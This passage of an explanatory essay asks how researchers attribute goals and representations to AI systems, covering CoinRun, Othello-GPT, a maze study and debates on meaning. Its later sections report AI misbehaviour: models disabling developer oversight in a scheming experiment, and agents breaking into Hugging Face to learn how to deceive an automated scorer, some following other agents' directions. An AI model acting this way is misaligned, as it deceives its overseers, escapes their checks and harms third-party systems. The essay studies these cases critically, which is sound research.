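We can predict the system's choice if the new situation was already common. Suppose that 90% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, that 80% of all patients would have it and recover on B, and that 50% would have it and fail to recover on A. After the change, at least 80% must recover on B and at most 50% on A, so the system will choose B whichever model it has learned. Experience of several environments also narrows the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can't rule out any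 choice if the system knows only that something has changed, not how.

Most of their results concern beliefs, but they also consider a system whose goal differs from the one the observer is tracking. Its goal might be health by its own standard, while the observer tracks the test result that doctors use. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two are related, the system's past behaviour implies nothing about its choices in a new environment. Assuming that they usually agree helps, but in the medical example the observer still can't rule out either treatment, even if a good test result means health by the system's standard 90% of the time. Researchers can learn more by looking inside the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using interventions to test whether a system merely appears to have a goal or has a mechanism that stores information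 about one.

### What competence requires

Bellot and colleagues assume that the system has a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a reason to expect one in very capable systems. It presents a proof that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if its *regret*, the gap between its performance and the best possible performance, stays below a fixed limit on a sufficiently varied set of simple tasks.

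An example shows roughly why this might be true. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. We tell a robot that it will push the door 100 times, and let it choose between the task of getting at least k openings and the task of getting fewer than k. A competent robot will choose the first task when k is 50 and the second when k is 90, switching at about 70. We can therefore infer its estimate of how often the door opens from its choices. With enough different tasks, we could do the same for everything its actions affect.

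The proof requires an agent that can achieve a variety of goals. A thermostat does its one job well without any model of the house, and a rat could press a lever efficiently using only a stored value for pressing. The result also takes the agent's goals as given and infers its model from those goals and its behaviour, whereas inverse planning infers the goals from behaviour and a model. We therefore can't use the result to predict what an agent will pursue when nobody has given it a task.

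*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about systems that can solve tasks in several different environments, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the later result to agents that can't observe everything and to cases that involve chance. In these proofs, an agent "contains" a model if someone who knew its policy could work out how the environment behaves. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has many uses, and that we can view even a policy as containing one implicitly. That may satisfy an interpretationist, but a realist will want to know whether the agent has a separate internal state that stands for the door and guides what it does, and the proofs don't settle this.

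## Goals and representations inside trained networks

A realist looking for an internal state that stands for a door has an easier job with a neural network than with an animal, because researchers can record and change everything inside the network. A *neural network* is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the connections between the units so that the network's outputs earn a higher score. Nobody writes a goal into the network, and pursuing any of several goals can earn the same score.

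### A coin that always lay on the right

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a network they had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The network earned a reward when the character reached a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. Once the network had become very good at this, the researchers put the coin somewhere else. The character still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, often going straight past the coin. It did this much less often when the researchers had moved the coin in a small share of the training levels.

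At least three descriptions of the network fit everything it did in training:

| What the network does | If the coin lies halfway along | If someone mirrors the whole level |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the coin | Goes to the coin | Runs left |
| Seeks the end of the level | Runs past the coin | Runs left |
| Runs right, seeking nothing | Runs past the coin | Runs right |

An agent that fit any of the three descriptions would earn a perfect training score. The result of moving the coin counts against the first description but doesn't distinguish between the other two. Distinguishing between them would take a test like the mirrored level.

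The history of the rewards doesn't settle what the network's goal was either. The network got rewards for reaching the coin and never for reaching the end of the level, so a theory that ties goals to what selection favoured implies that the network was running for the coin all along. This conclusion is as awkward as saying that the kimu, who climb towards red things, are looking for places without snorf.

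Behavioural tests also depend on someone thinking to move the right thing. If researchers could find a state inside the network that represented the coin or the end of the level, they might know in advance which one the network would pursue.

### Information, use and error

A network's *activations* are the numbers its units produce while it handles an input. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave reliably in ways that concern the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) also requires that the state can be wrong. Researchers can ask whether an activation carries the information,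 whether later processing uses it, and whether it can occur in error.

*Information* here means a reduction in uncertainty. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be to the left or right of the character, so there is one bit of uncertainty about its side. Knowing an activation that matches the coin's side 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activation carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin's side.

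Researchers usually look for information in a network with a *probe*, a small model trained to read one fact from the network's activations. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a language model (a network that predicts the next item in a sequence of text) that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that probes could still read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

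A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Othello-GPT's activations might have stored only the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from them. Things also commonly carry information that nobody uses. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but people don't use that information to navigate. In the coin network's training levels, any activation that carried information about the coin's position carried the same information about the position of the end of the level, because the coin was always there.

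To test whether a network uses a representation, researchers change its activations and see what happens to the output. In *activation patching*, they run the network on one input but replace some of its activations with those it had for another input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example. A small network receives four digits, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. For 0, 0, 0, 1 the right answer is "no", since only the first pair matches. Researchers suspect that certain units represent whether the first pair matches, so they replace those units' activations with the ones they had for 0, 1, 0, 1, where the first pair doesn't match. If they are right, the network will now answer "yes", as though neither pair matched, even though its input is still 0, 0, 0, 1.

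Othello-GPT passed a test of this kind. When Li and colleagues changed the activations that their probes had linked to a square, the model began to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no real game could reach, which is hard to explain if the information about the board came only from the probe. However, Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that some of the model's skill comes from a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single, coherent representation of the board.

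In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", activations linked to "rabbit" appeared before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted activations for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". Across 25 poems, the line ended with the inserted word about 70% of the time. So the model had a state that represented a future outcome and shaped the words leading up to it, at least for the length of a line.

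The test for error matters because neither of the other two shows that a state can be wrong. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip what she sees. She reaches left for things on her right, presumably because her visual system misrepresents where they are. Yet her internal states carry exactly as much information about the objects as they would without the glasses.

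Researchers can induce an error by patching, for example by copying the activations for "coin on the left" into a network while the coin lies on the right. If the character turns left, the network is acting on a state that does not match its surroundings. But patching may also put a network into a condition it would never reach by itself, so errors that arise naturally are better evidence. To use them, researchers need to find cases where the state occurs without the thing it supposedly stands for, and check that the behaviour follows the state.

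None of these tests solves the distality problem. Yetman deliberately leaves open whether a language model's states represent the world or only features of text.

### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B and examined its internal representations. The model moved through grids one step at a time towards a goal square. It received the whole grid as text, with one symbol for each square, and wrote out some reasoning before each move. The researchers ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open floors to mazes.

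The model did worse as the task got harder. On the grids used for the later analysis, the share of its moves that were the best available fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 67% in full mazes. The researchers then mirrored the grids, turned them by 90 degrees, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected any of their measures. A model that had only learned to go right would have failed when the goal was on the left, so these changes provide a kind of test that the moved-coin experiment did not.

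Probes could recover a rough map from the model's activations just before it began to reason. They identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 76% at best. They often marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, but their best guess was on average less than two steps from the right one, even on the largest grids. They were worse at finding walls. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, identified 39% of squares on grids where the more flexible one identified 76%, so the activations contain information about the map in a form that is hard to extract.

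Arghal and colleagues used these maps to examine the model's naturally occurring errors. If the model represented the goal in the wrong place, some of its wrong moves should have been right on the decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this to suggest that many failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal.

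That figure is less impressive than it sounds because, on open ground, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to the goal. A wrong move therefore has a fair chance of counting as right on any map that puts the goal somewhere else. It would help to know how many of the wrong moves would count as right on a map with a random error. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves slightly worse overall than the real grids did, though they should have done better if they captured what guided the model. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, the maps predicted its moves better than the real grids did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

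The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. Their decoder got the next move right 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42% before and 25% for a random guess. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more useful. From these, the decoder got all of the next five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The probes' accuracy in decoding the map also fell, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from a broad picture of the grid towards the next step.

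Random guessing is easy to beat, however, because routes often continue in a straight line. A decoder could beat it using only the rough direction of the goal, without finding any plan. Larger decoders didn't consistently do better than smaller ones, which supports the existence of a plan, because size should have helped if the decoder were computing the route itself.

Probes can read the map from the model's activations, but the evidence that the model uses it is the weakest. In preliminary tests, the researchers patched in activations from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they patched every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its move. Patching a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is close to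 giving the model a different grid, so the result is little help in identifying which internal state determines the move, and it does not yet establish that the model uses the map.

### The useless key

In another version of the task, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still nearly always reached the goal, and 97% of its moves were the best available. But it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key.

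The effect was small, since only about two moves in a hundred were mistakes toward the key. A random step on open ground would also bring the model closer to the key about half the time, so chance could explain much of the 75%. A further experiment gives some support for a preference for the key. The researchers offered the model two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and it picked up the key in 67% of runs. A model with no preference between the routes should have done so in about half. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% when the researchers removed the key, but with about a hundred runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

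Keys usually go with locks, and in games they usually help the player, so a key is decent evidence that picking it up will be worthwhile. Here the model had access to the whole grid, which contained no door. Its moves towards the key suggest that it sometimes responded to a sign of usefulness even though it had the information that the key was useless. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that associations from its training text competed with the goal in its instructions.

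The model's behavior resembles that of a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, but it doesn't show what the model's internal state was. The model may have briefly represented a door that wasn't there. It may have treated the key as worth having in itself. Or the instructions, which explained what keys and doors do, may have implied that the key mattered.

Changing the names would help separate these explanations. Researchers could tell the model that pebbles open doors and keys do nothing, then put both in a grid without a door. If the model still drifted towards the key, the word's usual meaning would be responsible. If it drifted towards the pebble, it would be responding to the function described in the instructions, but not to the fact that there was no door to open.

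### Do language models have beliefs and desires?

The model in the grid study usually reaches its goal, has a rough map and is sometimes distracted. Whether it therefore has beliefs and desires depends partly on which theory we accept. Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question into whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

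They are fairly confident that language models have representations. They go through the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet the conditions of each, including the condition that a selective process produced the states, which training satisfies. They are more tentative about desires, which in their view depend crucially on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They think the way models play games suggests that the outputs may be stable enough, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

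A user can ask a chatbot to argue for a policy and then against it, or to speak as a pirate who wants gold. If every change of instructions changes what the chatbot seems to want, we may learn more by attributing the goals to the instructions than to the model. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions.

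In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea argues that an agent also needs mechanisms that keep its goals coherent, a requirement that realists tend to overlook. For interpretationists, some coherence comes with any attribution of goals, but the internal states that realists look for could conflict. His example is someone who wants both food and the respect of his friends, and so holds back at a buffet. If this person weighed the two differently from moment to moment, each choice would undo the last, however well he worked out the means to each end.

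We could apply this to the useless key by measuring how many extra steps the model will take to get it. A model that took two extra steps for a key in one grid should do so in a similar grid, unless something relevant had changed. If the number of extra steps varied at random, the model would look more like an agent with one goal and a distraction than an agent with two goals. Shea treats agency as a matter of degree, so an agent can be somewhat incoherent, as people are.

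An internal state can also drive behaviour without representing anything. The philosopher Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such a state a *trigger*. When a nerve cell in the spine fires, a muscle contracts, but she denies that the cell represents the command "contract". She counts a state that directs behaviour as a representation only if it helps to bring about an outcome without depending on any particular behaviour. Such a state explains how a system can achieve the same result in changing conditions.

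By this standard, an activation that makes the CoinRun character press "right" wherever the coin is would be a trigger. An activation that made the character go left, go right or climb, depending on where the coin was, would be a much better candidate for representing the coin as something to reach. The "green" activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku also meet the standard fairly well, because the model wrote whatever words would lead up to "green" in that poem.

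Patrick Butlin, who takes a permissive view of acting for reasons, argues that systems that learn from reward, such as the coin network, meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. The coin network learned to link the picture on the screen directly to its next move, without predicting the results of its actions, so on Butlin's view it could be a minimal agent but would not act for reasons. His conditions are less demanding than Ward's, because an agent's outputs could serve a goal even if every state that produced them were a trigger.

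### Sceptics about meaning and intention

Other philosophers and linguists think that language models lack something more basic. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns the patterns in two people's messages well enough to pose as one of them. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

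Bender and others later described language models as "stochastic parrots", which string words together by probability without intending to communicate anything. They argue that we therefore supply the meaning ourselves when we read a model's output, as visitors did with Hans's taps.

Goldstein and Levinstein reject both objections. Some of their evidence concerns how much of the world's structure survives in text. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of the language model Llama 2. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model that had learned only from text, small grids of zeros with a single 1. After it saw examples of some directions, it could name others, even when the researchers rotated the grids so that the directions no longer had their usual names.

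This shows that a text-only model can learn how directions relate to one another. It doesn't fully answer Bender and Koller's objection, because the octopus might learn the same relations and still have no contact with the things they relate. The objection has less force against models that act. An agent that runs a command on a computer and reads the result gets feedback from the computer itself, including about its errors.

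The argument from training is weaker, because a model that learned by predicting words can still represent the world as a means of predicting them. Natural selection likewise favored toads only for leaving descendants, yet it produced cells that help them catch worms. Memorization doesn't explain everything either, since Othello has far too many possible games for Othello-GPT to have stored them all. Neel Nanda and colleagues watched a network learn to add as we do with hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It first memorized examples, but later represented the numbers as points on a circle and added them by rotation.

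Wu accepts that language models compress the patterns in their training data, but thinks it is unclear whether their processing responds to what their states are about or only to where those states lie in a statistical space. If patching a state changes a model's behaviour in a way that fits the state's supposed meaning, that is some evidence that the model is sensitive to that meaning. But a critic can describe the same change in statistical terms, so the dispute depends on what a theory of representation should explain.

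### The warning from ape-language research

Much of the public debate about goals in language models concerns *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that developers or users don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They think both fields have been too quick to attribute human traits.

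In early ape research, a chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, reportedly signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had unknowingly cued the signs they expected. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, mostly repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". A chimpanzee that had learned only that more signing brings more food would produce a similar sequence.

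Summerfield and colleagues attribute the failings of ape-language research to hype, researchers who badly wanted a positive result, reliance on anecdotes without control conditions, and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar weaknesses in work on scheming. In one experiment they describe, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable their oversight. Models sometimes disabled it, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the urgency in their instructions, much as Nim's trainers had supplied his signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask for better controls, clearer theories and less mentalistic language. They don't deny that models may scheme, and say they want more rigour because they take the risk seriously.

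Researchers who study scheming could reply that they can rerun a model thousands of times with one sentence changed, which nobody could do with Nim, and that they can examine its internal workings. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work that found activation patterns linked to deception in a commercial model and used such patterns to steer its behaviour. Researchers could also reply that the consequences of error are different, which justifies taking precautions on weak evidence but doesn't make the evidence stronger. If Washoe's teachers were wrong, they embarrassed their field, whereas a developer who waits for conclusive evidence of scheming may wait too long.

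### Why did the agents break in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported OpenAI's account at the time, that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, then sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main goal was to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

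The best evidence for this is that the agents needed solutions less than it seemed. Each had to exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string and submit it as proof. They had already worked out how to produce the right string for any task, so an agent that wanted only the answer could have submitted it and stopped. But the agents had read a published description of the test, and they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the string. Many had tasks that were impossible to do in the permitted way, so they looked for information that would help them deceive the scorer.

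OpenAI had not actually implemented any such check, so the agents' behaviour can't be a response to the check itself. It makes most sense as a response to what they took to be true. The same fact separates the two motives, because if the agents wanted correct answers, we would expect them to lose interest once they had them.

METR also had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak and label the motives in their written reasoning. The model labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. At least 86 therefore received both labels, so these totals are little help in judging which motive was stronger. Asked to pick each agent's primary motive, the model chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR says the motives were often hard to tell apart.

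Some of Summerfield and colleagues' warnings apply here more than others. The investigators do not seem to have seen only what they expected, because one of them, Ajeya Cotra, had assumed that the agents wanted answer keys and changed her mind (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). METR also counted motives across 100 agents instead of relying on a few vivid quotations. But a model labelled the motives, and METR's staff did not check the labels in detail. They had noticed that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of that same model. A useful control would have been to label the reasoning of agents that saw the same messages but didn't join in.

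A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influences its behavior. Summerfield and colleagues cite experiments in which a hint often changed a model's answer, but the model's reasoning mentioned relying on the hint only 20 to 30% of the time. Some of the agents may have joined the attack mostly because others told them to. The labels recorded a direct assignment in 25 cases and a wish to help other agents in 21. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

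A commenter on Cotra's essay offers the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and influencing the evaluator was a useful way to do so. This fits METR's finding if learning about the scorer was a way to pass. It explains less well why some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

A direct test would be to rerun the agents and convince them that the scorer checks only the string. If METR is right, most should submit the string and lose interest in the platform, but if they wanted solutions for some other purpose, or were following the group, they should carry on. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this case, METR could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted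 it after the incident.
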